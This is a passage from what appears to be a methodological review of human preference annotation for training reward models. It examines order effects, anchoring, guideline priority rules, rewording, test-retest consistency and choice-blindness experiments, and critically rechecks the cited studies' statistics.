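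If the decline is real, its cause is still unclear. Beck and colleagues lean towards fatigue or boredom, partly because the declines didn't follow the pattern they expected from context effects. Earlier tweets could also have changed how later ones looked, since a mild insult seems milder after a vicious one. Testing this would require showing the same tweet after different tweets, which the fixed order prevented. Annotators may also have learned the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who labelled attempts at social influence became faster and more confident as they went on. The change was largely for the better, so a later judgment that differs from an earlier one isn't necessarily worse.

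Smaller studies give examples of both contrast and drift. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) had the impression that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next ones seemed more objective and got lower scores. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether rhetorical contrasts in research papers were annoying. One of them labelled 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which came on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, where fatigue would have shown up, so the change came between days.

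Researchers often respond to sequence effects by giving each annotator a different random order. This keeps the effects from favouring particular items, but it makes annotators disagree more, since two people may judge the same text after seeing very different texts. The Estonian team thinks this explains part of the difference between its annotators' scores. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why people disagree about offensive texts, lists item order among the influences it doesn't account for.

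Shuffling items that have a meaningful order can also increase agreement between annotators. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019), crowdworkers heard or read people's utterances, either in conversational order or shuffled, and rated how energetic and how positive the speakers sounded. The ratings differed between the two orders, and agreement was slightly higher for the shuffled utterances. But the shuffled ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, because the rest of a conversation helps show how a speaker feels.

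None of these tasks asked people to choose between two responses. In a pairwise comparison, a general shift in strictness should largely cancel out, because the annotator is equally strict with both. Such a shift affects ratings more. If an annotator scores response A at the start of the day and response B at the end, any change in her standard becomes part of the gap between the scores. Contrast with earlier items works the same way, since a mediocre answer may get a higher rating after three bad ones. Fatigue could still affect comparisons by making annotators read less carefully and rely on position or another easy cue. Researchers could test this by randomising the order within each pair and checking whether the position effect grows over a session.

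### Scores, examples and claims shown in advance

Researchers who collect ratings sometimes show annotators a reference text with a score attached, to help them use the scale consistently. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, asked whether this improves judgment or just pulls everyone towards the same number. They had 77 crowdworkers rate three simple chatbots' replies to Reddit conversations. Each person rated 50 sets of replies for readability and coherence, using any number they chose. Half of the groups also saw a standard reply for each conversation, with a score of 100 for both qualities.

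The reference raised the average rating from 58.9 to 72.9 when people judged both qualities on one screen, and from 61.3 to 69.0 when each quality had its own screen. On the shared screen, readability went up by 18 points and coherence by 10. Unlike a uniform rise, an uneven one can change which of two responses scores higher. If a developer adds the two scores together, a response that reads well but wanders off topic could gain on one that is clumsy but relevant.

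The average combines very different effects on faster and slower participants. Among the 50 people who finished in less than the average time, the reference raised ratings by only about 2 points in either layout. Among the 27 slower ones, it raised ratings by 33 points on the shared screen and by 24 on separate screens, where the slower groups included only nine people. People who saw the reference also took longer on average, so time wasn't independent of the treatment, and the faster and slower groups may differ in other ways. The anchoring effect in this study came largely from a small number of people.

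It is also unclear how much of the rise is bias. Without a reference, raters who can enter any number have to invent their own scale, so seeing a good reply scored 100 also helps them decide which numbers to use. Santhanam and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of the score from that of the reply's text, because participants saw either both or neither. A group that saw the standard reply without a score would have shown how much the score adds.

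The reference made raters agree more in three of four comparisons. The largest change was for coherence on its own screen, where agreement (maximum 1) rose from 0.15 to 0.73. For readability on its own screen, agreement fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.84. Raters who all move towards 100 will agree more even if their judgment of the replies hasn't improved. High agreement after seeing a reference therefore shows that people are using a common scale, but showing that they are using it well requires a separate measure of quality.

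Koo and colleagues tested a cue closer to a suggested answer. They asked people to compare two model responses and added a false statement that most people preferred one of them, such as "85% believe that System Star is better". By their measure, people followed the claim in 47% of cases, compared with about 25% for guessing. An irrelevant remark that one system likes to eat oranges and apples had a smaller effect, at 35%. GPT-4 scored zero on both cues, so a judge with steady preferences doesn't automatically score high on this measure.

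A false majority is a stronger cue than most annotators encounter, and an unsure annotator may reasonably give weight to what others think. The nearest equivalent in real projects is a label that a language model suggests and the annotator checks. Kern and colleagues expect this practice to spread and warn that annotators may rely too much on the suggestion, but they didn't test this. NVIDIA let its HelpSteer3 annotators search the internet but barred them from using LLM tools, which also keeps a model's opinion out of the comparison.

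Annotators can also anchor on their own earlier answers, as those for HelpSteer2 may have done when they rated responses before comparing them. In *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023), annotators scored several qualities of each translation and then gave an overall score, and almost all of them filled in the form in order. The researchers suspect that the earlier scores influenced the overall score, and that a different order would have changed it. Asking some annotators for the overall score first would have tested this. The same test would work for HelpSteer2, with half of the annotators comparing responses before rating them.

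## Annotator instructions and priority rules

Guidelines are meant to influence annotators, unlike a reference score or a false claim about what most people think, which can sway them by accident. Developers use guidelines to define "better" and to decide which quality takes priority when two conflict, so a new rule can reverse a recorded preference without any annotator making a mistake. Annotators also react to phrasing, so rewording a guideline may change the labels even when the developer didn't intend to change the rule.

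### What developers asked for

Developers who buy preference data usually agree on the instructions with the vendor that manages the annotators. Lambert describes these instructions as intricate documents full of details, corner cases and priorities. The early weeks of a contract are partly for calibration, and buyers expect to discard more of the data from that period. Buyers also narrow down what they want as they go, so labels from the first and fifth weeks may follow slightly different criteria.

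OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT are the best-known public example, and OpenAI revised them during the project. It told contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when they judged the finished models. OpenAI explained that truthfulness and harmlessness were what it really cared about, but that prioritising them in training would have required difficult design decisions, which it left for later.

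The reward model therefore learned a different definition of a good answer from the one OpenAI used to grade the resulting models. This mismatch may be one reason that, as OpenAI reported, InstructGPT models wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size when a prompt asked for maximally biased text. Another possible cause is that OpenAI had also trained the models to imitate contractors' written answers, which followed the user's instructions.

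Anthropic gave its workers much less direction for the assistant data it published in 2022, which became HH-RLHF. It mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, since it aimed to test training methods rather than settle definitions. Workers judged the two qualities in separate conversations, so they rarely had to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and whoever trained on the combined data had to do so instead.

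NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer2 were closer to OpenAI's. Only 5.9% of the annotators' written reasons mentioned style, but this doesn't show that the guidelines kept style out of the labels. Annotators who know that style isn't supposed to matter have a reason to leave it out of their explanations, and a tidy layout can make an answer look more correct without the reader noticing. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the biases that pass from preference data into models, and notes that such biases often lie outside the criteria a developer thinks of giving annotators. To measure the effect of its instruction, NVIDIA would have needed a second group of annotators whose guidelines didn't put substance first.

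Some projects from 2025 and 2026 define "better" for a narrower purpose. The least-editing question in *Seed1.5-VL* favours a nearly finished answer over a brilliant but messy one. The separate record of leaks in *PrivacyAlign* lets a developer decide afterwards how much a leak should count. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of where people would tolerate an advertisement in a chatbot's answer, goes further. It gives definitions for six questions about each pair of answers, including which one reads more smoothly and which one feels less manipulative. The last question asks which answer the annotator prefers, "all things considered", with no rule for weighing the other five.

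### One pair under opposite rules

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter telling his landlord that he will stop paying rent until the heating works. Response A is a polite letter, ready to send, but it falsely claims that this is legal everywhere. Response B explains that tenants who withhold rent can face eviction in many places and suggests talking to a tenants' advice service first, but it doesn't include a letter.

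A wins under OpenAI's rule for training data because the tenant asked for a letter and only A provides one, but B wins under the rule for the final evaluation because A contains a falsehood that could lead to the tenant losing his home. The evaluation instructions let a much more helpful response win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject wasn't high-stakes. This exception doesn't help A because OpenAI counted legal advice as high-stakes.

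This pair would be harder for NVIDIA's annotators. They had to choose "much better" when only one response was correct, which favors B. But NVIDIA ranked instruction following alongside correctness, and only A does what the tenant asked. Two careful annotators could follow the same guidelines and give grades at opposite ends of the scale.

Suppose 90 out of 100 annotators apply the rule they were given and the other 10 pick the wrong response. The Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when A's reward is 2.2 points above B's under the helpfulness rule and 2.2 points below it under the truthfulness rule, so switching rules moves the gap by 4.4 points. By comparison, the tilt towards the second response in HelpSteer2 was about 0.13 points. Switching rules changes nothing for pairs in which one response is better in every respect, so the effect on a dataset depends on how often helpfulness and truthfulness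 conflict.

Two annotators would agree 82% of the time under either rule, because they match when both apply it correctly or both get it wrong (0.9² + 0.1²). A developer who checks only agreement would not discover that the annotators had followed the wrong rule.

Ai and colleagues' data include a real case where two definitions of "better" lead to opposite winners. They took 258 conversations, matched each with a short advertisement and placed it in one of four positions: before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Twelve students and researchers compared the positions two at a time, with ties allowed. Ai and colleagues then fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model that accounts for ties and for the order in which annotators saw the two versions. They scaled the strengths of the four positions to add up to 1, so 0.25 is average.

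When the advertisement wasn't marked as one, the late position scored 0.352 for overall preference and the end position 0.281. Annotators were also asked which advertisement they would be more likely to click if they had to click one, and on that question the late position scored 0.199 and the end position 0.325. Excluding ties, the late position beats the end position 56% of the time on preference and 38% of the time on clicks. Annotators answered both questions about the same pair on the same form, so differences between people or responses can't explain the reversal. The two questions measure different things, so a company has to decide which one to train on.

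### Collecting opinions or applying a standard

Anthropic's decision to leave "helpful" undefined is a flaw only if the aim was a particular kind of helpfulness. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) calls annotation descriptive if it invites people to apply their own views, and prescriptive if it asks them to apply one view set out in the guidelines. Descriptive labels work like a survey and can show which texts divide people. Prescriptive labels suit a company whose model has to follow one policy. The paper considers neither approach better in general but argues that projects should choose one. Projects that don't choose end up with labels that neither capture the range of opinion nor apply one standard consistently.

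To illustrate the difference, they randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, one with detailed guidelines and the other with only a short definition.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Implied use of the rarer label |
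|---|---|---|---|
| Question about personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 | 20% |
| Question about criteria, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 20% |
| Question about criteria, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 17% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, because raw agreement and kappa together determine the agreement expected by chance, which with two labels depends only on how often annotators use each one. All three groups used the rarer label at about the same rate, but annotators with detailed guidelines agreed more on which posts should get it. Guidelines can therefore change which items get a label while barely changing how often annotators use it.

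Asking people to apply criteria had no visible effect unless they knew the criteria in detail. The group with a short definition disagreed about as much as the group that gave personal opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. If preference annotation works the same way, a single line such as "put truthfulness first" may change fewer labels than the developer expects, because annotators would still have to decide for themselves what counts as a falsehood and which errors are small enough to ignore.

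The experiment has limits as evidence about preference data. Annotators gave yes/no labels to short posts and never compared two responses. The published results measure agreement, so they show that 20 people applied the detailed guidelines in much the same way, but not whether they applied them as Röttger and colleagues intended. Also, no group received a second set of detailed guidelines with a different definition of hate speech, so the experiment doesn't show how far a developer can steer the labels by choosing one standard over another.

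RLHF often uses descriptive labels for a prescriptive purpose. If workers judged by their own opinions, the reward model blends those opinions into a standard that nobody wrote down. The labels are also a poor survey of what people think. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's views on an item takes dozens of annotators and perhaps hundreds, and they mention a project that collected toxicity labels from 641 people for 15 examples. NVIDIA, by comparison, used three to five people per pair.

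A developer's purpose also determines how to interpret disagreement. If annotators are giving their own views, disagreement may reflect real differences of opinion, and a low kappa is little indication of data quality. Disagreement between annotators applying a standard means someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate, and Röttger and colleagues say it should prompt a correction. NVIDIA had written a standard but dropped the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement. This removed noise, but also the pairs most likely to show where the guidelines were unclear.

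Writing a standard has drawbacks too. Someone must decide whose view goes into it, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the process can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. Even very long guidelines, such as the 300 pages Facebook had for its moderators in 2021, leave gaps. But outsiders can read a written standard and object to it. People can criticise OpenAI for putting helpfulness first because OpenAI published that rule, whereas nobody can do the same with the private standards of Anthropic's workers.

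### The same instruction in different words

A priority rule changes what annotators are asked to judge, but instructions can also be reworded without changing the task. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) at Upwork, a freelance marketplace, tested whether such rewording affects people, as part of a larger study of LLM judges. They took other researchers' instructions for scoring responses and used a language model to write four rewordings of each. One original asked whether a response was "understandable", and a rewording asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend".

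Three annotators rated how far each pair of wordings required the same judgment, and the average was 76 out of 100. Ten experienced freelancers then scored 650 items, each with one of the wordings, and at least three people judged every item. No one rated the same item twice in a row under different wordings. The freelancers gave identical judgments 78% of the time, and Subasic and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80. They conclude that rewording affects people only slightly, and much less than it affects LLM judges.

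Like Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the study lacks a baseline from people judging under identical conditions, so it doesn't establish how much rewording affects people. Subasic and colleagues ran the same wording five times on the language models to see how much the answers varied without rewording. They describe no such test for the freelancers, although they attribute a drop of 0.07 in kappa to the rewording. Some or all of the 22% of judgments that didn't match could therefore be ordinary disagreement.

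The agreement figures are also hard to reconcile. The reported kappa is 0.80 and the raw agreement is 78%, but kappa can't normally exceed raw agreement. The 78% may be the share of items on which everyone agreed. The team may instead have rescaled kappa from its full range of −1 to 1, since it mentions normalising all its measures to run from 0 to 1. In that case, kappa would be 0.60 on the usual scale, and the freelancers would look much less consistent.

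To support their result, Subasic and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *NoSta-D Named Entity Annotation for German* (Benikova, Biemann and Reznicek, 2014), as finding that paraphrased guidelines reduced kappa from 0.81 to 0.72. That paper contains no such experiment and neither figure. It describes how a team marked the names of people, places and organisations in German sentences and improved its guidelines along the way.

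Benikova and colleagues had four annotators work with early versions of their guidelines and meet to discuss misunderstandings, then clarified the rules and added examples. Three new annotators, given only the revised guidelines, reached an average kappa of 0.74, up from 0.63, and annotated 180 sentences an hour, up from 120. Some of the improvement may come from the new annotators being better at the task, since no one used both versions. The revision also changed the content of the rules, so the result doesn't show the effect of rewording alone.

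That leaves the ten freelancers, who gave scores and yes/no answers rather than comparing pairs. A rewording might matter less in pairwise comparisons, because a general shift in strictness affects both responses and largely cancels out. It would still matter if the new wording changed how much weight annotators gave to each quality. For example, an annotator comparing a simple answer with a thorough but demanding one may call them equal when asked to look for the "understandable" response, but has a reason to pick the simple one when asked to look for the response that is "easy to comprehend".

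### Labelling an advertisement

Ai and colleagues kept the questions the same and collected judgments on the same 1,548 pairs of answers twice, once with the advertisement unmarked and once with the word "Sponsored" in front of it. Without the label, the late position scored highest for overall preference, at 0.352. With the label, its score fell to 0.252, and the end position's score rose from 0.281 to 0.364.

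The scores must add up to 1, so a change in one position's score affects the others, which makes the raw scores hard to compare. The table converts them into the share of non-tied comparisons that each position would win against the end position.

| Position of the advertisement | Wins against the end position, no label | Wins against the end position, "Sponsored" label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 32% | 33% |
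| Early in the answer | 46% | 36% |
| Late in the answer | 56% | 41% |

The "Sponsored" label hurt advertisements only in the two positions inside the answer. It made no difference to an advertisement in front of the answer, which annotators already disliked. A late advertisement can pass for one more piece of advice until the label makes it an interruption. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the label moved the gap between the late and end positions by about 0.6 points, more than four times the HelpSteer2 tilt.

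The finding rests on only 12 annotators. The 18,576 judgments amount to one per question for each pair in each condition, so on any single pair, an effect of the label can't be distinguished from a disagreement between two annotators. Ai and colleagues report very high reliability for overall preference, 0.966 without the label and 0.975 with it. They calculated it by splitting the conversations into random halves, but the same 12 annotators contributed to both halves. The scores would probably be similar with other conversations, but this is less certain with 12 other annotators.

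Both sets of judgments record real preferences, because people may reasonably feel differently about a sentence once they know that someone paid for it. It would be a mistake for a developer to train on the judgments made without the label and then label the advertisements in its product, because its reward model would have learned to favour the position that users like less once they see the label.

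### Which changes count as errors

Whether a changed label is an error depends on whether the developer meant to change what annotators were measuring. When OpenAI moved truthfulness ahead of helpfulness, it wanted annotators to prefer different responses, so a contractor who kept putting helpfulness first would have been making a mistake. If a developer only replaces a phrase with one meant to be equivalent, no label should change, and any consistent shift is a format effect. Several common cases fall between these two.

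Two wordings rarely mean exactly the same thing. The freelancers' colleagues put the average similarity at 76 out of 100, and Subasic and colleagues suggest in an appendix that adding "easy" may raise the standard a little. If annotators then mark more responses as unclear, they are following the instruction they received, and the developer would be wrong to have assumed that the new wording meant the same thing.

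Clarifications are harder to classify. The German team added rules for cases that its first annotators had handled in different ways. For preference data, an equivalent would be a new sentence saying whether a correct refusal beats a partly wrong answer. If nobody had considered the question before, adding that sentence is a new decision, though the developer may see it as explaining what the guidelines already meant. Labels collected before and after the addition then follow different rules. A developer that revises its guidelines in the early weeks of a contract will probably make many such decisions without recording them as policy changes.

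A rule can also change more than the developer intended. Annotators who must put truthfulness first may spend their time checking facts and stop noticing tone, or they may come to prefer short answers because these contain fewer claims to check. The developer only wanted truthfulness to take priority when it conflicts with helpfulness, not to favor shorter answers. Rules can also do less than intended. Röttger and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues that found racial bias in hate speech labels. Instructions aimed at that bias reduced it but didn't remove it.

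None of these experiments randomly assigned annotators to different priority rules and had them compare the same model responses. OpenAI changed its rule, but its contractors judged different responses at each stage, so the effect of the rule can't be isolated. A useful test would need three groups, one given a rule such as "helpfulness first", one given the same rule in different words, and one given "truthfulness first". Any difference between the first two groups, beyond what two groups given identical wording would show, would measure the error from phrasing. The difference between groups with opposing rules on pairs like the one about the tenant would show how far annotators follow a priority rule in practice. Any difference between those groups on pairs where helpfulness and truthfulness favour the same response would be an unintended side effect.

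## Asking the same annotator twice

Crowdworkers who rated responses disagreed with those who compared them, and freelancers who read one wording of an instruction disagreed with freelancers who read another. Those studies couldn't show how much of the disagreement came from the question, because nobody had measured how often people disagree when the question stays the same. The most direct way to measure this is to show one person the same item again, once she has had time to forget her answer. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, points out that researchers measure annotators' agreement with themselves far more rarely than their agreement with each other.

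### Ten people, three days apart

Ten people repeated side-by-side comparisons for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. They came from a larger study of chatbots that remember things about their users. Participants judged answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A language model wrote two answers to each question, one with notes about the participant's habits and recent activities and one without. Participants picked one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, the ten judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

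| First judgment | Same response preferred three days later | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

With 75 comparisons, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%. The uncertainty is larger than that range because ten people made all the judgments, and one or two careless annotators could noticeably lower the overall rate. People repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, as the Bradley-Terry model implies, but with samples this small, a 15-point gap would arise by chance about one time in six.

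Some of the 24 changed answers may have been moves from a preference to "about the same" rather than flips to the opposite preference. Participants had stated a preference on all 75 pairs the first time, so ties could appear only on the repeat. In the main study, 18% of judgments were ties. If the ten people chose ties equally often three days later, 13 or 14 of the changed answers were ties and 10 or 11 were flips, a flip rate of about 14%. The flip rate can be at most 32%, if all 24 changes were flips.

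Ties also affect the comparison with Bansal's experiment, in which ratings and comparisons favoured the same response on 66% of the pairs where both produced a winner. The 68% for repeated tasks may count ties as disagreement. Excluding ties could raise that figure to as much as 83%, which would make people repeating one task clearly more consistent than two groups using two formats.

Other features of the design could raise the agreement rate. After three days, annotators may still remember a pair of answers to their own question. If each response stayed on the same side of the screen, a habit of favouring one side would look like a stable preference.

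### What a flip rate implies

Suppose that none of the 24 changed answers was a tie, so the flip rate really is 32%. Let p be the probability that an annotator picks response A each time she sees a particular pair, and assume that her second choice doesn't depend on her first. She picks A twice with probability p² and B twice with probability (1 − p)², so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An annotator who has an 80% chance of choosing one particular response in every pair would repeat 68% of her choices on average, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

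An annotator who has a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and guesses on the other 64% would also repeat 68% of her choices. She repeats all of the fixed choices (36%) and, by chance, half of the guesses (32%). Converse divided the public into people with opinions and people who answer at random, and this example divides pairs of responses in the same way.

A developer would want to treat these two annotators differently. If everyone leans 80 to 20 toward the same response in each pair, each judgment contains some information, and a majority of five people picks the favoured response 94% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of about 1.4 points on every pair. If people are guessing on 64% of the pairs, a majority of five on those pairs is still a guess, and the right gap is zero. More judgments would help identify those pairs but couldn't reveal a preference that people don't have.

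A third round can't distinguish the two cases, but a fourth can. With two possible answers, three judgments either all match or split two to one. A unanimous set contains three matching pairs of rounds, and a split set contains one. The share of matching pairs is already known to be 68%, so 52% of the sets must be unanimous, whatever caused the flips.

| Result of four rounds | 80–20 lean on every pair | 36% fixed, 64% guessing |
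|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 41% | 44% |
| Three to one | 44% | 32% |
| Two to two | 15% | 24% |

When an annotator judges each pair four times, the share of unanimous results differs so little between guessing and a moderate lean that a researcher relying on it would need about 2,300 pairs to tell them apart. The splits are more informative, because guessing produces many even splits and a moderate lean produces many three-to-one results. If the researcher counts unanimous, three-to-one and even results separately, about 120 pairs would usually be enough.

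Real annotators probably fit neither description exactly. Repeat rates differ with preference strength, which suggests that p varies between pairs. If p were the same for every pair in a group, the repeat rates would imply p = 0.71 for slight preferences and 0.85 for strong ones. If annotators instead had either a fixed preference or none, they would have been guessing on about half of the pairs where they had called one response "much better". That seems unlikely, although the students who reversed their preferences between bets had also reported strong preferences.

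The repeat rate is also an unreliable ceiling for a reward model's accuracy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences and describes this as approaching the 73.9% that people repeated. But if someone would choose one response in a pair 80% of the time, a model that always predicts that response is right 80% of the time, while she repeats her own earlier choice only 68% of the time. A repeat rate of 73.9% is compatible with a ceiling anywhere from 73.9%, if people have fixed views on some pairs and guess on the rest, to 84.6%, if they lean equally strongly on every pair. The model could therefore be about 1 percentage point below the ceiling or about 12.

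Repeated judgments can also show how much of the disagreement between people comes from different tastes. Suppose one annotator picks A 90% of the time and another picks it 50% of the time. They agree with themselves 82% and 50% of the time, an average of 66%, but they agree with each other only 50% of the time. The difference, 0.16, equals (0.9 − 0.5)², and the same formula works for any two annotators. If test-retest agreement and inter-annotator agreement on the same pairs are equal, people have the same leanings and all their disagreement comes from inconsistency. This comparison isn't possible for the ten participants, because each judged answers to questions that nobody else had asked.

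### Repeated ratings in existing datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments in two datasets that other researchers had collected. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains people's scores, from 0 to 100, for how harmful a request is. The team used a program to measure how similar two prompts are in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. They kept pairs scored by the same person if the similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, and called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 or more points.

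The main results for PRISM are hard to reconcile. Ghafouri and colleagues count 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 19.9%. They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of her pairs, and that the two scores in a pair differed by 23.7 points on average. The first two figures could both be true if a few people supplied most of the consistent pairs. The average is harder to explain, because if 80% of the pairs were less than 15 points apart, the other 20% would have to be about 60 points apart on average.

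The mismatch probably arises because the main results combine a count from the small set of pairs with a median and an average from a set 64 times as large. An appendix lists the larger set, which has 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. Of these, 54.9% are inconsistent, which fits both the median of 56.4% and the average difference of 23.7 points.

The team matched the prompts but not always the responses, so neither 19.9% nor 54.9% is a flip rate. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the small set, 135 have identical prompts but only 65 have identical responses. In most of the others, a person gave different scores to different answers to the same question, as annotators are supposed to do.

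Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many of the 43,933 pairs share a response, but the inconsistency rate suggests that most of the differences in scores come from differences between the responses. The rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar (0.6) or identical (1.0), which the team presents as a sign that the result is robust. But if people were giving unstable scores to similar material, their scores should move closer together as the material becomes identical. A flat rate makes more sense if the responses differ.

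In PluriHarms, 100 people scored seven pairs of similar requests, and 240 of the 673 pairs of scores (35.7%) were 15 or more points apart. No request appeared twice, and the team considered only three of the seven pairs equivalent. In the other four, it expected people to rate one request as more harmful. In one of those four pairs, one request asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it keeps about its students. Based on the appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results were people who rated the more harmful request higher by more than 15 points, as the team expected.

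The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. Of their 281 pairs of scores, 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. The averages below show that people's scores changed in two ways.

| Equivalent pair | Average score for each wording | People whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank executives' education | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Searching an app for security flaws | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
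| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, many individuals changed their scores a lot, but in both directions, so the average barely moved. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, so most of the large changes went the same way. Adding annotators would average out the changes for the app but not the drop for the reactor. Ghafouri and colleagues judged the two reactor requests to be the same in substance, but one told the operator to ignore alarms and the other to suppress automatic shutdown, so some annotators may have seen a real difference. The annotators were scoring requests, so these results don't show how often someone would choose a different response.

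### Four explanations for a changed score

To study true repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which the same person had scored the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The two scores in each pair differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The team then sorted these pairs into four categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example, with one person's scores | Cases |
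|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference to report | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot, and more than one view is reasonable | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misread the task or the response | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
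| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view that isn't fully settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The team recommends treating each category differently. A developer should exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, and improve the question where people construct preferences. For artifacts, the developer should improve the form or use more careful annotators. Genuine preferences are fit for training, and where they differ between people, the developer should represent the disagreement instead of averaging it. A model that treats every changed score as random error could not make these distinctions, even if it allowed some annotators to be noisier than others.

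Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common these inconsistencies are. They selected the 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, and they don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores. If PRISM contained 100 identical repeats, 44% would be inconsistent, compared with 4.4% if it contained 1,000. A changed score also doesn't necessarily mean a reversed preference. An annotator whose score for a response falls from 87 to 54 may still prefer it to the alternative.

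A response's score may also depend on what else the annotator saw. If she rated the greeting next to three warmer ones once and three broken ones another time, both 10 and 100 could be sensible scores for how it compared. The published cases give the prompt, the response and the scores, but not the other responses on the screen. The topic of the conversation also matters. In an exchange about slavery, one person gave 90 and 59 to the same reply agreeing to change the subject.

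Some scores may not reflect judgments. Several of the examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, including the greeting, have a score of exactly 50, and an annotator who wants to get past an item quickly might well leave or enter the midpoint. If that happened with the greeting, it would belong with the artifacts, since the problem was how she filled in the form.

The categories also depend heavily on the conversation's topic. All 18 cases involving greetings or thanks were classified as non-attitudes, while none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks were. The team takes this as support for its taxonomy, but the pattern partly results from its coding rules, which treated greetings as content on which nobody could plausibly have a preference. The team concedes that someone with no opinion and someone with a very unstable one can produce identical scores.

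High consistency doesn't prove that a judgment is valid. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else. She would pass every repeat test, and so would someone who always picks the longer response.

### Swapped choices

People can be unsure of a choice minutes after making it. Wu tested this by adapting a 2005 experiment in which psychologists asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choices. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure the psychologists called choice blindness.

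Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific and showed each 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some choices, a new page showed one response, labeled as the participant's choice, and asked for a written reason. On four of the 20 trials, this page showed the response the participant had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and all 18 objections came from 11 people.

Participants had already clicked on their choices when the swap took place, and an ordinary project would have stored those clicks, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of stored preference labels are wrong. Wu argues that a participant who notices the swap but stays silent corrupts the training data as much as one who doesn't notice, but that would be true only if the platform took its label from the second page.

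The experiment measures whether people check a claim about their own recent choice, not whether they would choose the same way again. Whether she had a firm preference or had guessed, someone could miss the swap because she trusted the page, saw only one response and had no reason to look for a trick. Wu didn't ask anyone to repeat a comparison, and lists test-retest stability as future work.

The written reasons suggest that fewer than 91% had fully accepted the swap.

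| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this wasn't the response she had chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit her original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Gave reasons too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant praised a response for going into more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, but only the response she had originally chosen did that. She may have remembered her choice without checking the page. The clearest cases of people adopting the response they had rejected make up about a fifth of the swaps. In one, a participant chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then defended a factually wrong answer as "specific and accurate". These shares are approximate because language models sorted the reasons, with some manual checking.

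In a final questionnaire, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine people described the manipulation even though they had never objected to it. They may have stayed silent partly out of politeness or because they wanted to finish a paid task.

Most people will explain whatever choice they are shown, so asking annotators to explain a recorded choice is a poor way to find recording errors. Wu mentions one such error, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples and went unnoticed for months until someone inspected the data by hand. NVIDIA's annotators explained choices that nobody had altered, but Wu's participants gave reasons of similar length for choices they hadn't made. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the stated quality decided the choice.

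### Stable averages and unstable judgments

Some measures of reliability can be high even when individual judgments are unstable. In their study of advertisements in chatbot answers, Ai and colleagues report a split-half reliability of about 0.97. They compared the scores of four positions in one half of the conversations with the scores of the same four positions in the other half, which doesn't measure whether an annotator would give the same answer twice.

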